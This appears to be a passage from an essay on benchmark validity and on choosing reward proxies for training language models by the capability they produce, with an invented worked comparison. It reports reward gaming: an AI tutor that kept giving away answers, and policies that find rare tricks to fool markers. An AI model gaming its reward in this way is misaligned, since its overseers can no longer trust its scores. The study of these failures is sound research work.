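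Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues point out that this could mean that some are bad measures or that their makers understood the subject differently. Capability benchmarks labelled "reasoning" often agreed as closely with benchmarks under other labels, such as "knowledge", as with one another. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. A company could perhaps raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning, without making it less biased in other respects.

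These correlations have the same weakness as those between grammar scores and essays. Large models tend to be better at both reasoning and knowledge, so the two can correlate even if training a model only for the reasoning benchmark would not improve its knowledge.

Consequences get less attention in this literature. Caban lists evidence for validity from a test's content, its relation to outside criteria and its relation to other measures, but not from its effects. Some frameworks do include effects. In *Measurement to Meaning*, for example, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) name consequential validity among the kinds of validity that an AI evaluation may need. Even with such a framework, someone still has to find out what effects a given benchmark has had.

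Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks determine which systems developers build, because the winners receive prestige, citations and trust, and that well-funded companies gain at the expense of smaller laboratories and some groups of users. By Messick's rule, many of these harms would be matters of policy, since even a perfectly accurate benchmark could favour whoever can afford the most computing power. Their argument is mainly philosophical, supported by episodes rather than measurements. For example, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said of the Llama 4 models that the company had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His statement is evidence of pressure to score well, but choosing which model to enter for a test doesn't change what the models have learned.

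The two papers most relevant to washback, by Kalai and colleagues and by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, rarely use this vocabulary and instead discuss incentives and unfair comparisons. Much as in education, researchers who study the effects of tests seem to work largely apart from those who study validity.

### Decisions that nobody outside can see

In Sri Lanka, Wall and Alderson could observe classes and ask teachers why they had chosen an exercise. Nobody has that kind of access to most AI developers, who seldom publish their training data or the reasons for their choices. The technical reports that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite are the closest thing to a teacher's account. They show that benchmark results guided some decisions about training data, but they cover only a few models and don't show what the developers would have done without the benchmarks.

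In the other cases, researchers have to infer the cause from the finished models. Kalai and colleagues write in the 2026 version that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they select data and algorithms. Most of these researchers worked at OpenAI, so they may well know this from experience, but they give no example of a developer changing a decision because of a score.

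A change in scoring on a known date would make the inference safer. Suppose one popular benchmark of factual questions began to subtract 3 points for a wrong answer, while a similar one kept the old rule. If the next models declined to answer more often on both, the cause might be the new rule or customers' complaints about false answers. If developers also published the scores of the versions they chose not to release, outsiders could see whether developers began choosing more cautious models after the change.

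## Choosing a training proxy by the capability it produces

A developer could choose a training proxy by experiment, though outsiders can seldom tell why it chose one over another. It could train copies of the model on different proxies, see which copy does the real work best, and use the proxy that copy was trained on. Researchers in reinforcement learning had posed the problem of choosing a proxy this way for simple simulated agents by 2009.

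### The optimal reward problem

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness measure used to judge it. It defines an optimal reward function as one whose trained agent achieves the highest average fitness across the environments it may face. By this definition, the reward doesn't have to resemble the fitness measure.

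In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating added to its fitness, but it could not eat while it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, and the many that did better than the best reward based on eating alone all penalised thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step if it was not thirsty and −0.05 if it was, a difference of 0.04. If a reward put too much weight on avoiding thirst, the agent ate too seldom. Singh and colleagues found the best difference by comparing the fitness each reward produced, and could not have found it by judging how closely drinking resembles eating.

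A thesis by Sorg, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), treats the problem as one of designing rewards for "bounded agents", meaning agents with limits on what they can compute or represent. Language models are bounded in this sense too. Let *π*₀ be a model before training, and let *C*(*π*) be a policy's score on the target capability. The problem then has two levels:

- Lower level: train *π*₀ on reward *r* with a fixed budget, and call the result *π*ᵣ.
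- Upper level: choose the *r* for which *C*(*π*ᵣ) is highest.

Neither level includes the correlation between *r* and *C* over the untrained model's answers, though a high correlation may be a reason to try *r*. The best *r* also depends on *π*₀ and the budget. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two levels for agents in general and measures *C* on versions of the environment held out from training. Frederiksen and Collins asked much the same question about educational tests when they proposed systemic validity.

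### Searching for rewards and tasks

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to small language models. One model proposes rewards by combining simple checks, such as whether a task succeeded and how its early, middle and late steps scored. A policy trains on each proposed reward, and its score on held-out validation tasks becomes the first model's reward. Finally, a fresh policy trains on the best proposed reward and is tested on tasks not used in the search.

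The table gives success rates on household tasks in a text-based simulation, averaged over four seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as which answers the policy samples.

| Reward | Familiar kinds of task, new objects and instructions | Kinds of task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 71.1% | 29.7% |
| Plain average of all the checks | 85.4% | 30.5% |
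| Best reward from the search | 89.1% | 65.0% |

Averaging the checks led to a large improvement on the kinds of task the policy had practised, but this did not carry over to other kinds. The search helped less in mathematics, because a correct final answer is already a good reward. On a test called MATH, the success-only reward led to a score of 59.1 per cent, the plain average to 54.9 and the best reward from the search to 60.5. The search also requires a lot of training, since eight rounds with eight proposals each would take 64 training runs before the final one.

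*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) describes a search that needed less compute. A large language model wrote 50 reward functions over five rounds, and the researchers tried each in a short training run on a model with 3 billion parameters. The whole search took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card.

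Researchers have also selected training tasks by their effects. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each in one of six social environments, and tested every copy in all six. Training on haggling in an environment called Craigslist raised the score in another, Marketplace, from 0.174 to 0.491. Training in Marketplace raised the Craigslist score by less, from 0.318 to 0.502. The paper used these results to decide the order in which to train one model in the environments. *TRACE* (2026) starts from a model's failures on a target benchmark and builds practice environments around them. On a second benchmark, the resulting model did slightly better than one trained directly on the target benchmark, with one more perfect score and an average similarity to the desired result that was 0.052 higher.

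### A procedure for work that no program can score

Cheng and colleagues could have a program score the target as often as they liked, but a developer that wants sound reports may have only a few hundred hours of expert reading. The procedure below is designed for that case. It combines the two-level problem with a random-reward control and Messick's demand for causal evidence. None of the works cited here describes the whole procedure.

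1. Define the target. Write down what a sound report must do and how a reader would tell, perhaps as a chain of claims like Kane's.
2. List a few candidate proxies, including some that don't look like the target.
3. Train a copy of the same model on each proxy, with equal computation.
4. Add two comparison arms: the untrained model, and a copy trained on a reward that carries no information.
5. Ask experts to judge reports from every arm without knowing which arm wrote them, on tasks unlike any of the proxies.
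6. Test every arm for side effects.
7. Repeat each training run with several seeds.

The uninformative reward in the fourth step could be a coin toss for each answer, on the same prompts as the proxy. Picking rewards at random is a different control. When Ahmadi and colleagues added five randomly drawn rewards to their three standard ones, the trained model's F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall) was 0.047, compared with 0.609 with the standard rewards alone. Some of the five evidently made the model worse. This shows that the choice of rewards matters, but not how much a model would improve if its reward carried no information.

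The tasks in the fifth step should be unlike all the proxies, because otherwise the model trained on the most similar proxy has an advantage. *GlyphBench* (2026) follows part of this design by comparing a model trained on games with one trained on mathematics and one trained on code, using reasoning tests outside the game environment. If some of those tests were mathematics problems, the model trained on mathematics would have an advantage on them. For a developer interested in reports, neither games nor mathematics problems would be a fair test, so the experts should read reports.

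To look for side effects, the developer can start by testing abilities the model already had. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) checked a model after reinforcement learning on a particular application and found that code editing, following instructions, handling long texts, reliability of knowledge and mathematics stayed level or improved modestly. Such checks can miss losses in abilities that were not tested.

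A bad method can also produce a good result, as an experiment with AI tutors shows. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) rewarded a tutor for how much a student simulated by a language model improved at mathematics. Earlier researchers had tested the student on the problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view, so the tutor could earn the reward by giving away the answer. Macina and colleagues instead hid everything the tutor had said and tested the student on a variant with different numbers or a different story. If the student solved a share *p* of its attempts before the lesson and *q* after it, the gain was (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) when *q* was larger than *p*. A student that went from 40 to 70 per cent had a gain of 0.5, or half the possible improvement.

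Giving away the answer no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either. A tutor trained on the gain alone still gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations, and its student gained as much as the student of a tutor trained with penalties for giving away solutions and for making false statements. Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". A developer that compared only the students' gains would have judged the two tutors equal. A person or another model had to read the conversations to find that one tutor was giving away answers.

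### An invented comparison

Suppose a developer wants a model that writes sound reports and is considering two proxies. In proxy A, the model picks which of four paragraphs is missing from a published report. In proxy B, it picks the better of two reports. Experts then mark the model's new reports out of 100. All the figures in this example are invented, and those for the trained arms are averages over three seeds.

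| Arm | Score on its own training task, before and after | Mark for reports | Gain over untrained | Gain over uninformative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 40 | – | – |
| Uninformative reward | – | 44 | 4 | – |
| Proxy A | 55 → 90 | 47 | 7 | 3 |
| Proxy B | 62 → 74 | 52 | 12 | 8 |

A developer that watched only the training scores would choose A, which rose by 35 points while B rose by 12. The reports favour B. Only 3 of A's 7 points over the untrained model, and 8 of B's 12, are attributable to what the proxy rewards. (This assumes that random rewards would have led to 44 on either proxy's prompts. To be safe, the developer could run a separate control for each.)

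Seeds matter because two runs of the same training never come out quite alike. Suppose the marks of runs within an arm have a standard deviation of 2, including disagreement among the experts. With three seeds in each arm, the standard error of a difference between two arms is

√(2²/3 + 2²/3) ≈ 1.6.

B's lead of 5 over A is about three standard errors. If the developer estimates the standard deviation from the nine trained models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that lead runs from about 1 to 9. For A's gain of 3 over the control, the interval runs from about −1 to 7, so training on A may not have improved the model's report writing at all. The developer can choose B without training more models, but would need about eight seeds per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 3.

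Side effects could still reverse the choice. If B's copies invented sources twice as often as the untrained model, a gain of 8 marks might not be worth having. Before it sees the marks, the developer should decide how much of a side effect it will tolerate, since afterwards it will be tempted to excuse the side effects of whichever proxy produced the higher marks.

### Why not train on the target itself?

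A developer that can use experts' marks to compare four arms still needs a proxy for training, because using those marks as the reward would take far more of them. The example has nine trained models and one untrained one. If each writes 40 reports and two experts read every report, the comparison takes 800 readings, or about 270 hours at 20 minutes each. In the training runs of Zhang and colleagues, the policy wrote 8,192 answers in every round. Marking one round's answers once each would take about ten times as many readings as the whole comparison.

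The developer could use those 800 readings to train a reward model, and this is a better version of the objection. The reward model would be another proxy with its own errors, so it belongs in the comparison as another arm. The experts would have to judge that arm's reports with fresh readings.

Even if expert judgement were unlimited, it would not necessarily be the best training reward, because a limited agent may learn the target better from a different one. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. The designer cares only about how many worms the bird eats, but the bird can't see a worm until it reaches it and doesn't keep track of where it has looked.

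| What the agent learned from | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Random movement, no learning | 0.0060 |
| Reward for eating only | 0.0000086 |
| Reward mostly for actions not taken recently, partly for eating | 0.0745 |
| An agent that can keep track of where it has looked | 0.1153 |

When rewarded for the true objective, the bird did far worse than it would have by moving at random. When rewarded mainly for doing something new, it searched the corridors and ate about 65 per cent as many worms as the agent without the handicap. Razin and colleagues found a milder effect in language models, where training on some proxies at first raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. Rewards still have to be compared by how well the trained agent achieves the true objective, but the agent need not be trained on that objective.

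Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this advantage disappears for an agent without limits. In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Once that limit reached eight steps, no other reward beat the true objective. A proxy chosen for a weak model may therefore stop being useful as models improve.

### How the comparison can mislead

Choosing the best of several scores favours whichever candidate was lucky. With the example's three seeds per arm, an arm's average has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the developer compared two equally good proxies, the winner's score would be too high by 0.65 points on average. With 50 equally good proxies, it would be too high by 2.6 points. Ahmadi and colleagues ranked their 50 rewards on the same 1,319 test questions they used to report their results. Their best combination of rewards had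 an F1 of 0.795, and averaged 0.785 when they retrained with it on three seeds. The improvement over 0.609 is too large for luck to explain, but they tested the retrained models on the same questions, so the rewards may suit those questions better than others.

Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping one test out of the search. The developer in the example could do the same by having new experts mark new reports from the winner and the control. But new experts won't help if they share the old ones' tastes, so for some reports the developer could instead count factual errors, or check whether people who relied on the report made better decisions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) gives another reason to repeat the training, since rewards found by its automated search could be overfitted to a single seed.

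Developers will also want to run the comparison on small models to save money, but the ranking may not hold for large ones. Macina and colleagues used one training method on tutors of several sizes and compared their replies with a human teacher's, using a scoring model that had played no part in training. The scoring model rated the 4-billion-parameter tutor's reply above the teacher's 30 per cent of the time before training and 78 per cent after. For the 27-billion-parameter tutor, the figure rose only from 82 to 89 per cent. The largest tutor also came from a newer version of the model family, so size may not be the only cause. The training helped at both sizes, but a developer that extrapolated from the small tutor would have greatly overestimated the gain for the large one. The ranking of two proxies that are 5 points apart on a small model could easily reverse on a large one.

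A developer could run the comparison at two model sizes to see whether the ranking holds, then try only the two best proxies on the full model. Some of these runs may eventually be unnecessary. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts the policy that a new reward would produce from policies already trained on other rewards. When training penalises drift from the original model, the ideal policy gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to *π*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*), where *π*₀(*y*) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Averaging two rewards then amounts to averaging the logarithms of the two policies' probabilities. For example, if one policy is four times as likely to write report X as report Y, and another is equally likely to write either, a policy trained on the average reward should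 be twice as likely to write X as Y. Hamidieh and colleagues report that an approximate version often works even for rewards that are not simple combinations of old ones. Experts would still have to read what the predicted policy writes.

Some effects appear too late for a short comparison to detect. Singh and colleagues ran a second experiment in which food appeared only in the second half of an agent's life, inside boxes. Every reward produced zero fitness for the first 10,000 steps, so comparing fitness at that point could not have identified the best one. By then, the best reward had already trained the agent to open boxes, so the agent could eat as soon as food appeared.

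Training can also remove behaviour whose benefit comes later. A good tutor gradually withdraws help and sets work for the pupil to do alone, but the benefit takes weeks to appear. Macina and colleagues rewarded their AI tutor separately for each conversation about a single problem, and it largely stopped doing this. The training also more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their answers, which helps within one conversation. A longer comparison would catch some of these losses. Others depend on how people use a model over months, so the developer also has to watch what happens after release and keep the earlier model in case it needs to switch back.

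### Where schools are a poor guide

An education ministry could not copy this procedure, because it would have to let some schools teach for two years towards marks awarded by coin toss, and parents would not accept that. A child who spends two years preparing for a bad test can't get them back, while a developer who discards a badly trained copy loses some computing time. Effects that Messick left to policy, such as lost music lessons, are a large part of the case against a school test, but they have no close equivalent in a training run.

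A policy in training also gets far more practice than a pupil. A pupil might write 30 essays in a year, so she may never discover a successful trick that appears in only one answer in a thousand. In a round of 8,192 answers, a policy would produce the trick about eight times, and the algorithm would make it more likely each time. Markers who are good enough for a school examination may therefore be too easy to fool in training.

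Published criteria also work differently for a policy than for a pupil. Frederiksen and Collins wanted pupils to understand what markers look for so that they could use it in their own work. A policy can learn to satisfy a criterion from the reward alone, without being told about it. Anthropic's experiment with permitted shortcuts suggests that explaining the criteria in the prompt may still change what the policy learns, but the explanation may not help it in the way it helps a pupil.

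A model's abilities don't necessarily improve together the way a pupil's tend to. The model that Huan and colleagues trained to imitate solutions got much better at mathematics but much worse at tasks such as following instructions. Evidence from schools that practicing one skill helps with another is therefore a reason to include a proxy among the candidates, but not a reason to skip comparing them.

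Results from simulated students call for the same caution. The parameters of the student that Macina and colleagues used never changed. It "learned" only in that it had its own side of the conversation available during the test, whereas a human pupil has to remember the lesson later. Only a trial with human pupils could show whether a tutor trained with such a student teaches children anything.
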